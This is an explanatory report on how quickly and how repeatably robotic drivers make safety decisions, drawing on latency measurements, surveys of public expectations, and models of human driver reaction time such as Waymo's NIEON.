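# Deterministic, sub-second safety decisions by robotic drivers

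## What a robotic driver must decide, and what "deterministic" means

A robotic driver, which regulators call an automated driving system (ADS), is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a car, with no human at the wheel. Many times a minute, it works out where the car is, what surrounds it and what to do next, then sends the result to the steering, motor and brakes. People tend to expect these decisions within a fraction of a second, and they expect the same situation always to produce the same decision. Engineers use "deterministic" for the second expectation, and some also use it for the first, which causes much confusion.

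### From a footstep to the brakes

Take a car at 50 km/h on a city street. A pedestrian steps out from between parked vans, 25 metres ahead.

The car first senses the street with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), which each take readings at their own rate. A lidar that sweeps the street ten times a second may pass the gap between the vans just before the pedestrian steps out, so it can take up to 100 milliseconds (ms) to register her. Perception software then turns the readings into objects. Neural networks detect a person, and tracking software matches her to earlier readings to estimate her speed and direction. In parallel, localization software works out where the car is. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, which is partly guesswork because she may carry on, freeze or jump back. The planner then chooses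 the car's path and speed for those same seconds. It may brake hard, or brake less and steer around her if no cyclist is in the way. In the last step, actuation, control software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle and sends the command across the car's internal network.

End-to-end latency is the delay from the sensor reading to the command reaching the brakes or steering. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes the time data spend moving between programs, which can be a large share of the total. The illustrative budget in InfoQ's *Optimization in Automated Driving* allows 100 ms for the whole process, a common engineering target. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source robotic driver, and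 got very different results.

| Stage | Budget in InfoQ's example | Mean that He and Shi measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 ms | not measured |
| Preparing the sensor data | 15 ms | 91 ms |
| Localization | not listed | 31 ms |
| Perception and tracking | 40 ms | 281 ms |
| Prediction and planning | 20 ms | 119 ms (planning) |
| Safety check of the plan | 5 ms | not listed |
| Control and actuation | 10 ms | not measured |
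| Total | 100 ms | 522 ms |

Passing messages between programs, which means converting, copying and queueing data, took 369 of the 522 ms. The vehicle ran a March 2024 release of open-source software, so these figures do not carry over to a commercial robotaxi fleet. The imbalance also appears at a much smaller scale in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), where a miniature car on a printed track took a median of 59.5 ms from camera capture to motor command. The neural network took only 2.5 ms of that. The slowest frame took 308 ms.

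Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe Autoware as a graph of programs that run on different clocks rather than one after another. Perception runs on a 100 ms timer and control on a 30 ms timer, so about three successive commands can use the same perception output.

### What a delay costs in metres

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres every second, and each 100 ms of delay therefore adds 1.4 metres of travel at full speed. The stopping distance is that travel plus the braking itself:

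distance = v × delay + v² / (2a)

In this formula, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 7 m/s², firm braking on a dry road, the second term is 13.9² / 14, or about 14 metres. Formulas for a safe following distance extend this calculation to include a car ahead that may also brake.

The pedestrian is 25 metres away, and the car needs 13.8 metres to brake to a stop. That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.81 seconds, for everything that has to happen before braking begins. This is the deadline, the latest moment at which a result is still useful or safe. A car that starts to brake after 100 ms stops with nearly 10 metres to spare, and one that takes 522 ms still has 4 metres. With a delay of 1.04 seconds, the car hits her at 24 km/h. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it travels about 21 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits her at 42 km/h. These are best-case figures, because they assume that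 the brakes reach full force at once and that one pass through the pipeline is enough to recognise her.

### Fast on average, and never late

The slowest runs, rather than the mean of 522 ms, determine whether decisions reliably meet the 810 ms deadline. In the measurements by He and Shi, the slowest 5% of runs took longer than 789 ms and the slowest 1% took longer than 1,037 ms. Between 1% and 5% of decisions would therefore have come too late for this pedestrian, even without counting the time for sensor capture and actuation.

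Tail latency is the delay in the slowest runs, and jitter is the variation in delay from one cycle to the next. A robotic driver that always takes 600 ms has no jitter and never misses this deadline. One that nearly always takes 200 ms but occasionally takes a full second has a much better average but is more dangerous. The project abstract *Real-Time Computer Vision in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes some of the confusion to professions using "real time" differently. In computer vision it often means high average speed, whereas for builders of safety-critical systems it means predictable timing.

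The second usage is old. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) defines a real-time system as one whose correctness depends on both what its results are and when they arrive. It distinguishes hard deadlines, after which a result has no value, from soft deadlines, after which it keeps some value. The braking command fits neither category neatly. Braking that starts at 0.9 seconds is too late to prevent the collision, but it reduces the impact speed to about 15 km/h.

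One way to assess whether a system decides on time is to measure its slowest runs. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, rates safety-critical tasks by the delay that 99.9% of runs stay within. Its designers chose that level partly because a test then takes about a day rather than weeks. But a system that makes ten decisions a second would still exceed that delay about once every 100 seconds of driving, so this measure can't show that a system is never late.

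The other way is to calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a piece of software can take on given hardware. TTTech Auto's *Real-Time Scheduling for Safe Autonomous Driving* defines it over all possible inputs and execution scenarios. Engineers can find this bound for a small control routine, but Yano and Azumi doubt that they can find a useful one for a whole robotic driver. The running time depends on how many objects are in view, the state of the hardware and what else the computer is doing. A single bound that covers all this becomes too pessimistic to be useful, while adding a margin to the slowest measured run may still fall short of the true worst case. They conclude that nobody can rule out rare missed deadlines, and that the car needs a safe way to handle them.

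### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Repeatability, the engineer's sense of "deterministic", means that the same starting state and inputs always give the same output. Timing predictability guarantees that the output arrives within a known time. Behavioural predictability, the passenger's sense, means that people can foresee what the car will do. Writers use the term inconsistently. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test facilities for automated vehicles, includes both consistent outcomes and time limits in one definition, while Electronic Design's *The Processor Pipeline Behind Real-Time AI*, by a manager at the chipmaker AMD, uses "determinism" for timing alone.

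A system can be repeatable without responding on time. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, counts a digital logic circuit as deterministic even though the delays of its gates vary, because the specification covers only which outputs follow from which inputs. By the same standard, a program is repeatable even if it takes 100 ms to find the pedestrian in a given image on an idle computer and 2 seconds on a busy one.

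It is just as easy to build a planner that is always on time but not deterministic. For example, a planner could try random paths for exactly 50 ms and then return the best one so far, which may be different every time.

In a car, though, the two properties are linked, because a late result changes the next program's input. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a planner issues a command every 20 ms based on the latest objects found by a detector. In one run, the detector finishes image 3 in time for the planner to use the result. In another, it is slightly slower, so the planner uses the result from image 2. The car receives a different command even though the camera images are identical and each program is repeatable on its own.

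Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, found nondeterministic behavior in a brake assistant published as a demonstration by AUTOSAR, the car industry's software consortium. Five programs pass camera frames from one to the next. Most of them run every 50 ms and read from a buffer that holds one item, so a new frame can overwrite one that hasn't been read. Over 20 runs, the share of lost or mismatched frames ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%, apparently depending on when the programs started. The software wasn't meant for the road, but a test engineer who saw only the best run would have thought it nearly flawless. The researchers made it repeatable by giving each message a time stamp and each step a fixed time allowance, such as 25 ms for the vision program. This added delay, because every step must now allow for the worst case even when it finishes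 early.

Behavioural predictability does not follow from the other two. A neural network may give the same output for the same image every time, and on schedule, yet brake for a pedestrian in a grey coat and not for one in a brown coat, which nobody in the car could foresee. A car that always gives way at crossings but stops a few centimetres earlier or later each time is predictable, even though its behaviour is not strictly repeatable.

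*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes close to measuring the passenger's sense of "deterministic". It tests whether a braking policy remains consistent part-way through a stop. A car that brakes at a constant 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop. After 5 metres it has slowed to 40 km/h and needs another 8.8 metres, so the total is unchanged. Seven of the eight autopilots tested were not consistent in this way. A car that would brake safely from one point might not do so if the policy started afresh from a later one. The test examined braking functions, not people's expectations, but an onlooker who sees such a car begin to slow has less reason to trust that it will stop.

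*Determinism*, an article in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on what one counts as input and as behaviour. Engineers can replay a recording or a simulation and compare the outputs, but they never get exactly the same input twice on the street, where even the light on a pedestrian stepping off a kerb will differ.

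### Better choices that take longer

The learned models that score best on driving benchmarks are also slow. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a pool of published models on one type of graphics processor. The conventional networks took 63 to 85 ms per plan and scored up to 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates planned paths for safety, comfort and progress. Two newer kinds, vision-language-action models and world models, took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and text into driving actions, while world models learn to forecast how a scene will develop. The newer models with a published score reached 89.4 to 91.2. A car at 50 km/h travels 57 metres in 4.1 seconds.

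The same researchers then tested several models in a real car, with a safety driver and a top speed of about 14 km/h. The model with the highest score took 1.5 seconds from image to plan, missing the 1.2-second deadline, and completed none of its five trips along a 143-metre route. An older model with a score of 84.1 completed all five. Delay alone does not explain the difference, because the second-highest scorer also failed every trip although it missed the deadline by only 4 ms, and the older model still completed the route after the researchers deliberately added a second of delay.

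In models that reason in text, much of the time can go into generating the text. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a model that takes 83 ms on a real vehicle to output only a path, while an explanation of 166 tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 4.5 seconds. Differences in text length also cause jitter, and may account for part of the variation between scenes in *FactorDrive* (2026), whose model averages 3.46 seconds.

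The speed gap is closing. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay of a 10-billion-parameter reasoning model from 717 to 151 ms with almost no loss of accuracy. *RT-VLA* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one and got comparable driving scores in less than a fortieth of the computing time. Other designs split the work. *SWIFT* (2026) has a fast path that acts within about 110 ms and a slow one that takes 942 ms to update the model's picture of its surroundings.

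Verification, which means showing by proof or systematic test that a system meets a stated requirement, is the harder part, and a faster model is not automatically easier to verify. A few lines of algebra can show whether the constant-braking rule is consistent. No check that short exists for a network with billions of parameters, so engineers have to test it at length and retest it after each change. When Huang and colleagues retrained their reliable older model on 2,667 local samples, it made fewer errors on recorded drives but then drifted out of its lane on both road trips.

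### Checked beforehand, or checked on the move

Engineers can verify a robotic driver before deployment, when they have months to cover whole classes of situations. They can also build in checks that run while the car is driving. Such a check has a few milliseconds (5 in the budget from InfoQ) and covers only the car's current plan in its current situation. For example, it can test whether the path stays clear of the pedestrian or whether the planner has produced any output.

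Stankovic and Ramamritham describe how to handle a late result. Let D be the deadline and C the longest time that a simple fallback routine can take. If the complex program has not finished by D − C, the fallback starts, and it is certain to finish in time. In the pedestrian example, D is 0.81 seconds. Suppose that an emergency-braking routine needs at most 0.05 seconds to get the brakes working. The large model has until 0.76 seconds to produce a plan. If it has not done so by then, the emergency-braking routine starts. Only the fallback needs a guaranteed maximum running time, and it is small enough for engineers to establish one before the car goes on the road.

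Autoware has a fallback of this kind, which Yano and Azumi call the minimal-risk maneuver. It keeps copies of parts of the localization, planning and control software, some of them on a second computer, so that the car can still make an emergency stop when the main system fails. A timer of this sort catches a late plan, but not one that arrives on time and steers into the pedestrian. Any check of the plan's content has to fit into the same 0.81 seconds.

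## Surveys and simulator studies of what people expect

Surveys about self-driving cars mostly measure trust, worry and willingness to ride. The larger ones don't cover whether people expect a robotic driver to act the same way every time and within a fraction of a second. Their results are still relevant because they show how much people expect in general.

### What the surveys asked

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in April 2026, reports seven years of survey answers. Each year, between 1,804 and 2,218 US drivers watched a video about the levels of automation and then answered questions online. The levels run from 0, where the car gives only warnings and momentary help, to 5, where it drives itself anywhere at any time. Today's robotaxis are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves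 only under some conditions.

In 2025, 80.6% of drivers surveyed were extremely or very concerned that Level 5 technology might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver stays responsible. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell over the seven years, as did comfort with the idea of riding in a fully automated taxi. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "malfunction" meant. It could cover a car that brakes for a shadow one day and not the next, a computer that stalls for a second, or a dead battery, so the figure shows a fear of failure in general.

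Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, put 46 questions to 352 people recruited through social media, a survey website and university e-mail. Respondents described their own speed, following distance, lane changes and braking, and then how they would want a self-driving car to do the same things. Cautious answers scored 0, moderate answers 0.5 and aggressive answers 1. People's own driving averaged 0.482, and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.381. Only those who already trusted the technology wanted a car that drove much as they did. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, found the same overall preference for caution among 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama.

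Wanting a car to drive cautiously is different from wanting it to react quickly, and slower driving gives the car more time to react. At 40 km/h instead of 50, the time available to react to the pedestrian 25 metres ahead increases from 0.81 to about 1.46 seconds.

*Individual Differences and Expectations of Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2021), a University of Michigan study, surveyed 443 US drivers in the summer of 2018 about their expectations of a self-driving car. They rated its overall driving, effectiveness and safety separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The average works out at 3.9, just below the midpoint. Drivers with 12 years' experience or less averaged 4.94, while those with more than 45 years averaged 2.79. The published test statistics are about four times as large as these averages could produce with 443 people, as if the analysis had counted everyone four times.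 Some of the smaller differences, such as those between education levels, may therefore be chance, but the gaps by age and experience are large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

People also describe what they expect as a list of features. *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024) asked 211 members of a test-driver panel what a Level 3 car would do, meaning one that drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. Over 90% expected early warnings and 85% expected automated lane changes, but most did not expect the car to cope with snow or heavy rain. The expectation of early warnings is about time, but it concerns the driver's reaction rather than the car's.

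An undated poll of a thousand British people for Vanarama, a vehicle-leasing company, came closest to asking about speed. Highways News headlined its report *80% of people think they could react quicker than a driverless car*, but the reported answer was that 80% thought they could spot a hazard *better*. People also tend to overrate their own driving, so the poll may reflect their confidence in themselves more than the reaction time they expect from a machine.

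| Survey | People | Nearest question to consistency | Nearest question to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | about 2,000 a year | concern that the technology might malfunction | trust in the car to avoid a crash |
| Craig and Nojoumian | 352 | none | preferred style of braking and accelerating |
| Zhang and colleagues | 443 | effectiveness | effectiveness or safety |
| Metz and colleagues | 211 | whether the system is always available | early warnings |
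| Vanarama's poll, in Highways News | 1,000 | none | spotting a hazard better than the car |

None of these surveys asked whether a car should respond identically to identical situations, or how many tenths of a second it may take to respond. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing people two videos of the same car meeting the same pedestrian, with the car starting to brake at a different moment in each, and asking whether the difference bothers them.

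One difficulty is that "expect" can mean "predict" or "require". Someone can require a lift never to stop between floors and still suspect that it will. The surveys mostly measure predictions, and many of those are pessimistic. Craig and Nojoumian cite an older survey by the car-parts maker Continental in which 54% did not believe that automated vehicles would function reliably. Those respondents may well have wanted consistent, fast decisions without thinking they would get them.

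### Where the expectation might come from

The idea that a machine never gets tired or distracted has the most direct support, because riders bring it up themselves. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had used robotaxis and took 22 rides themselves. One rider liked not having to worry that the driver was looking at a phone. Another said a robotaxi does not lose its temper when somebody cuts in. The researchers list consistent behaviour among the main advantages riders saw.

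This is a loose, passenger's sense of "deterministic". Riders also praised a fixed pick-up point, working air conditioning and the absence of cigarette smoke, none of which depends on the planner. The interviewees were all between 19 and 29 and had chosen to try a robotaxi, so they may be more favourable than the general public. The interviews are still better evidence on consistency than the big surveys, because nobody had suggested that answer to the interviewees.

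Experience with ordinary computers may also shape what people expect. A calculator gives the same sum every time, with no noticeable wait, and people might naturally expect the same of a computer that drives. There is little evidence that they reason this way, although the industry's marketing encourages them to. For example, in its coverage of the CES 2023 electronics show, the trade publication WardsAuto gave faster response as one measure of whether automated cars outperform human drivers, and described new chips that identify hazards rapidly. One of Deng and He's riders drew the opposite conclusion about a computer driver. She doubted that it could match human reflexes, which often act before conscious thought, and she thought that code written by people could not be perfect.

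A third explanation is that people need to foresee what a car will do before they can trust it. Craig and Nojoumian include predictability in their adopted definition of trust, meaning that someone's actions are consistent enough to forecast, but they do not test it. A University of Michigan simulator experiment, described in *Put your trust in an automated car* (Bainbridge, 2019), comes closer to testing it. In the experiment, 32 people rode in a simulated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, asked for permission or said nothing. People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand, while explaining them afterwards was no better than giving no explanation.

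This suggests that passengers want to know what is about to happen, and that a good reason given too late does not make up for the surprise. But Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, pointed out that a car needs computing power to predict its own actions and sometimes has to act first. The 0.81 seconds available to brake for the pedestrian is too short to speak a sentence.

Other road users also need to foresee the car's actions. In a case study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers met automated cars where an on-ramp joined a main road. Some were frustrated because they could not tell what the cars would do, and one called them "aggressive, reckless". Five of the 13 participants said they responded by taking the initiative and seven by driving more conservatively, so a car that is hard to predict also makes the people around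 it harder to predict.

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, by Petkac, Sato and colleagues, describes a 1996 experiment in which Muir and Moray studied people supervising a simulated industrial process. Muir and Moray expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. They found the reverse order, although later replications complicate the result. If something similar holds for cars, newcomers may begin with a general belief that the machine works and start to care about its consistency only after some experience.

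### The legal argument for predictability

In their legal analysis *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, Surden and Williams (2016) argue that the law could have a role in making self-driving cars more predictable. People avoid a great deal of harm by guessing what others are about to do. For example, a pedestrian who sees a driver glance to the left can guess that he hasn't noticed her, because her mind is much like his. A self-driving car's movements may be harder to anticipate because its sensors and software work differently from a person's eyes and brain.

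In negligence cases, courts commonly ask whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is harder to answer if nobody can say how the car was likely to behave. Riders in Deng and He's study raised a related worry about who would be accountable for an accident.

The argument is a good reason to want behavioural predictability, but it doesn't show that the public expects it. It also isn't a reason to require repeatability, because a car's behaviour can be easy for a pedestrian to predict without being repeatable.

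### Sudden stops and unexplained braking

Riders interviewed by Deng and He complained that robotaxis behaved unpredictably. One said that something like a bag, possibly puffed up by the wind, appeared in front of the car, which switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road. Another said her car repeatedly braked hard as drivers in Wuhan changed lanes or overtook. A third recalled a car that kept letting others go first and stood still for more than half an hour.

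One of the researchers panicked during her own ride when the car began to move abnormally slowly. She wanted to get out but could not see an emergency button. She eventually found a telephone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody told her what had gone wrong. The slow driving frightened her because she could not explain it or end it.

Riders have complained about robotaxis in the United States as well as in China. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes as American services expand.

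Such accounts can't show how often these things happen, and they provide little evidence about the cause. A passenger who feels hard braking can't tell whether the robotic driver detected a hazard late, detected one that wasn't there, or responded promptly to a cyclist she hadn't seen. Engineers would need the car's logs to distinguish a timing fault from a bad choice.

Craig and Nojoumian describe an experiment by Shahrdar and colleagues in which people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated self-driving car for about ten minutes. Participants reported their trust every two minutes as the car drove well or badly. Their trust rose and fell with the driving style, and Tolbert and Nojoumian add that it could recover after faulty behaviour if enough safe, defensive driving followed. However, the participants were never in danger and had to stay for the rest of the ride, whereas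 a frightened customer can call a different taxi next time.

Trust may also suffer among people who have never been in a robotaxi. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage, such as reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through active police scenes, has added to public doubts, but its survey did not test this explanation. According to Tolbert and Nojoumian, a 2020 study by Mühl and colleagues found that people trusted a robotic driver less than a human one even when both drove equivalently.

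### Rules or judgement

Many of the riders who praised consistency also wanted some flexibility at times. One told Deng and He that a human taxi driver would make a quick, illegal U-turn where a robotaxi goes on for perhaps another kilometre to find a legal one. He wanted the car to be able to bend a rule slightly, provided that passengers were safe and the limits were clear. He also wanted to choose between a faster ride when he was in a hurry and a smoother one for an elderly or pregnant passenger. Another rider missed the human ability to sense whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

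Experts have similarly mixed wishes. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), they wanted the car to behave like a predictable "good driver", but not to be so cautious that it disrupted traffic.

These wishes conflict less than they seem to. On a street where everybody edges forward to claim a gap, other drivers expect a car to do the same. A car that waits for a perfectly clear road follows a simpler rule, but the driver behind may not expect it to wait. The rider in Wuhan thought the hard braking there had a similar cause, because the robotaxi followed the rules and had to brake whenever other drivers broke them by cutting in. Even the man who wanted the rules bent asked for a clear boundary, so he also wanted to be able to predict what the car would do.

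Strict consistency can also cause deadlock. One of Deng and He's riders was in a robotaxi that met another at a turn, and neither moved for what he guessed was ten or twenty minutes. His screen showed that there was a car ahead, and he supposed that the other car had received the same message. If he was right, each of two identical policies had made its car wait for the other. Computer networks have long used random delays to break such ties. If each car waited for a random time before trying to move, one would probably go first, so a slightly less repeatable system would serve the passengers better.

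A passenger may accept a car that varies how it takes a tight turn but still want it to act consistently in an emergency, such as by braking for a child every time. Surveys about "self-driving cars" in general cannot separate these two preferences, and designers need to know both.

### What people say and what they do

People can be wrong about their own preferences. Tolbert and Nojoumian describe a 2017 experiment in which Basu and colleagues first asked people how they wanted an automated car to drive. Participants said they wanted a style like their own, but in a simulator they preferred a more cautious style, which they believed was their own. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that a car must always act the same way might never notice if its braking point moved by a metre. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the braking point.

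Petkac and colleagues compared stated trust with behaviour directly. They analysed video of 25 drivers who each went through eight near-misses in a simulator. Half of the scenarios took place at intersections and half at highway merges, and in half of all the scenarios something blocked the view of the other car. All the drivers had the same simulated car, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the other that the simulation would do all the driving and they need only be ready to take over on request. They called these the Level 2 and Level 3 groups, after the automation levels at which drivers have those duties.

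Both groups filled in two trust questionnaires before and after the drives. The Level 2 and Level 3 groups did not differ significantly on either, averaging 3.56 and 3.70 on one and 6.88 and 8.53 on the other. The researchers also scored the position of the drivers' hands from 1 (resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at the top of it), and took higher hands as a sign of lower trust. They scored it at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it. On this measure the groups did differ, averaging 3.60 for Level 2 and 2.45 for Level 3. In both groups, the hands moved up slightly as the danger approached.

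The researchers conclude that questionnaires miss part of what drivers feel. They may be right, but they had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, which alone could explain the difference. Within the Level 3 group, drivers who reported more distrust held their hands lower, the opposite of what the measure assumes. The study is fair evidence that questionnaires and behaviour can give different results, but weak evidence that behaviour is the more accurate measure. Because the experiment varied neither the car's reaction time nor its consistency, it could not show which matters more to trust.

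The decision to ride is also hard to interpret. The woman who doubted that a robotaxi could match human reflexes had ridden in one twice. Another of Deng and He's interviewees said she rode because the robotaxi cost her seven or eight yuan, while a taxi would have cost about 30.

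## Studies of how fast human drivers respond

Companies and regulators often compare a robotic driver's response time with that of a good human driver, but the human's response time depends heavily on the situation.

### Why there is no single reaction time

In a laboratory, reaction time is clearly defined as the time between a signal, such as a light coming on, and a person's response, such as pressing a pedal. In 2000, an influential review by Marc Green applied this idea to driving and proposed standard times of about 0.7 seconds for an event drivers expect, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for something that suddenly enters their path.

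Response times are hard to measure in real traffic because there is seldom a clear signal, such as a light coming on, to time them from. Suppose a car on a side road approaches a junction where it should give way. A driver on the main road can see it for several seconds before it fails to slow down, so it isn't obvious when to start timing the driver's response. Even brake lights are a poor starting signal when two cars are approaching a red light, because the driver behind already expects the car ahead to brake.

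Drivers also respond faster when a conflict escalates faster. In four simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, the average response time ranged from 1.04 seconds in the group following 1.3 seconds behind to 3.16 seconds in the group following 2.5 seconds behind. An earlier analysis of many such experiments found that the time gap between the vehicles explained 88% of the variation in average response time between experiments. A fixed response time will therefore be too long for some situations and too short for others.

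Drivers also sometimes wait before responding. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response when an oncoming car enters the driver's lane. Waiting can be sensible because the other driver may notice the mistake and steer back, and a driver who had already swerved into the opposite lane would then be in the way.

### From surprise to response time

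Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has built a model of human response called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time. In the model, the driver expects one thing, sees evidence of another, and acts when the evidence is strong enough to change that belief.

For example, an analyst might watch a recording of a car braking suddenly on an open road. The analyst first writes down what the driver behind would expect, which is that the car will carry on. The analyst then marks the onset of surprise, when the first evidence against this appears. Brake lights count only if the driver had no reason to expect them. The second mark is where the evidence becomes unmistakable. For a car ahead, this is when its image widens in the driver's view by 0.05 radians (about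 3 degrees) per second. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time.

Waymo's researchers did this for 36 crashes and near-crashes from a large American study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They left out drivers who were drowsy or had looked away, and fitted a straight line to the rest:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If all the evidence arrives at once, the model responds after 0.63 seconds. If the evidence ramps up over one second, the response takes 1.10 seconds, and if it ramps up over two seconds, 1.57 seconds. These figures include the time it takes the driver to move a foot to the brake and the car to begin slowing.

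The line describes rear-end conflicts, and Waymo has fitted others for different situations, but it can illustrate the case of the pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If she is already in the car's lane when she comes into view, the ramp-up time is zero. NIEON's braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², so from 50 km/h the car stops after 22.3 metres, 2.7 metres short of her. If the evidence takes a second to build up, because she first appears at the kerb and might still stop there, the car hits her at about 29 km/h. The open-source robotic driver that He and Shi timed took 522 ms on average, excluding sensor capture and actuation, so it may be no faster than an attentive person when the danger is obvious at once.

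The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.55 between ramp-up time and response time, so the line explains about 30% of the variation between events. Two analysts placed the marks by hand and discussed a case only if their marks differed by at least 300 ms, nearly half of the model's shortest response time. Still, the line explained 62% of the variation between the averages in the four simulator experiments, which the researchers had not used to fit it. Green's 1.25 seconds would have been far too short for three of the four.

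### How Waymo sets its strictness

Waymo makes the test harder by lowering the line's intercept, which is 0.63 seconds in the rear-end example. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) compare this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because a collision is more likely to injure someone on foot or on a bicycle.

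The company sorts its test scenarios into groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, its robotic driver must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON, though it may do worse in individual scenarios. A collision counts as a serious-injury event when the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

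NIEON also has the benefit of hindsight, because the simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and counts whichever turned out best. A person would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and give it as one reason why beating the model in every scenario isn't practical.

### Reconstructed fatal collisions

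*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's robotic driver in simulations of real fatal collisions. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work used police reports, photographs and other records to reconstruct 91 of the 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017.

The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's system. In 52 simulations it replaced the driver whose surprising action had started the conflict, and none ended in a collision. In another 39 it had to respond to someone else's action. It avoided 20 of those collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, and in three cases another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering, and the researchers also tested NIEON in these.

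Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%. NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. All six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Waymo's system had a lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it responded earlier.

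A difference of two collisions is small, but the comparison favored NIEON in one respect. NIEON took over from Waymo's system at the start of each conflict, so it benefited from that system's careful driving up to that point. The sample, though, contains only collisions that people had failed to avoid, so it can't show how the robotic driver performs in situations that people routinely handle well.

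Scanlon and colleagues simulated computing delay, which matters most for the question of late decisions, by giving each part of the software its 95th-percentile running time. Each part finishes within that time in 95% of runs. They call this conservative because the parts are unlikely to all be slow at once. But it excludes the slowest 5% of each part's runs, including any rare stall of a second or more. The study is therefore evidence that Waymo's system usually responds earlier than an attentive human, but it doesn't show that the system always does. The simulations of Waymo's system also date from 2021, so they describe much older software than Waymo was running when the paper came out in 2026.

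### The Reference Driver

NIEON's response time is fixed once an analyst has marked the recording, and its manoeuvres come from a short list. A newer model, the Reference Driver, computes both when to respond and what to do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents the model. Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

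The simulated driver perceives the other vehicle through the size of its image and how fast that image grows. It cannot detect growth below a certain rate, so it takes longer to recognize that a distant car is braking. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. This bias weakens if the other vehicle breaks a rule.

At each time step, the model calculates how badly the simulated driver's current plan fits preferences such as avoiding collisions, keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking harshly. This misfit is called surprise, and the model adds it up from one step to the next. The driver keeps its plan until the total reaches a threshold. The model then samples a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that is lower when a plan's likely results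 match the driver's preferences or when the plan is likely to yield useful information.

In one run, two cars travelled at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals. The simulation calculated the total of 1.4 seconds rather than using it as a setting.

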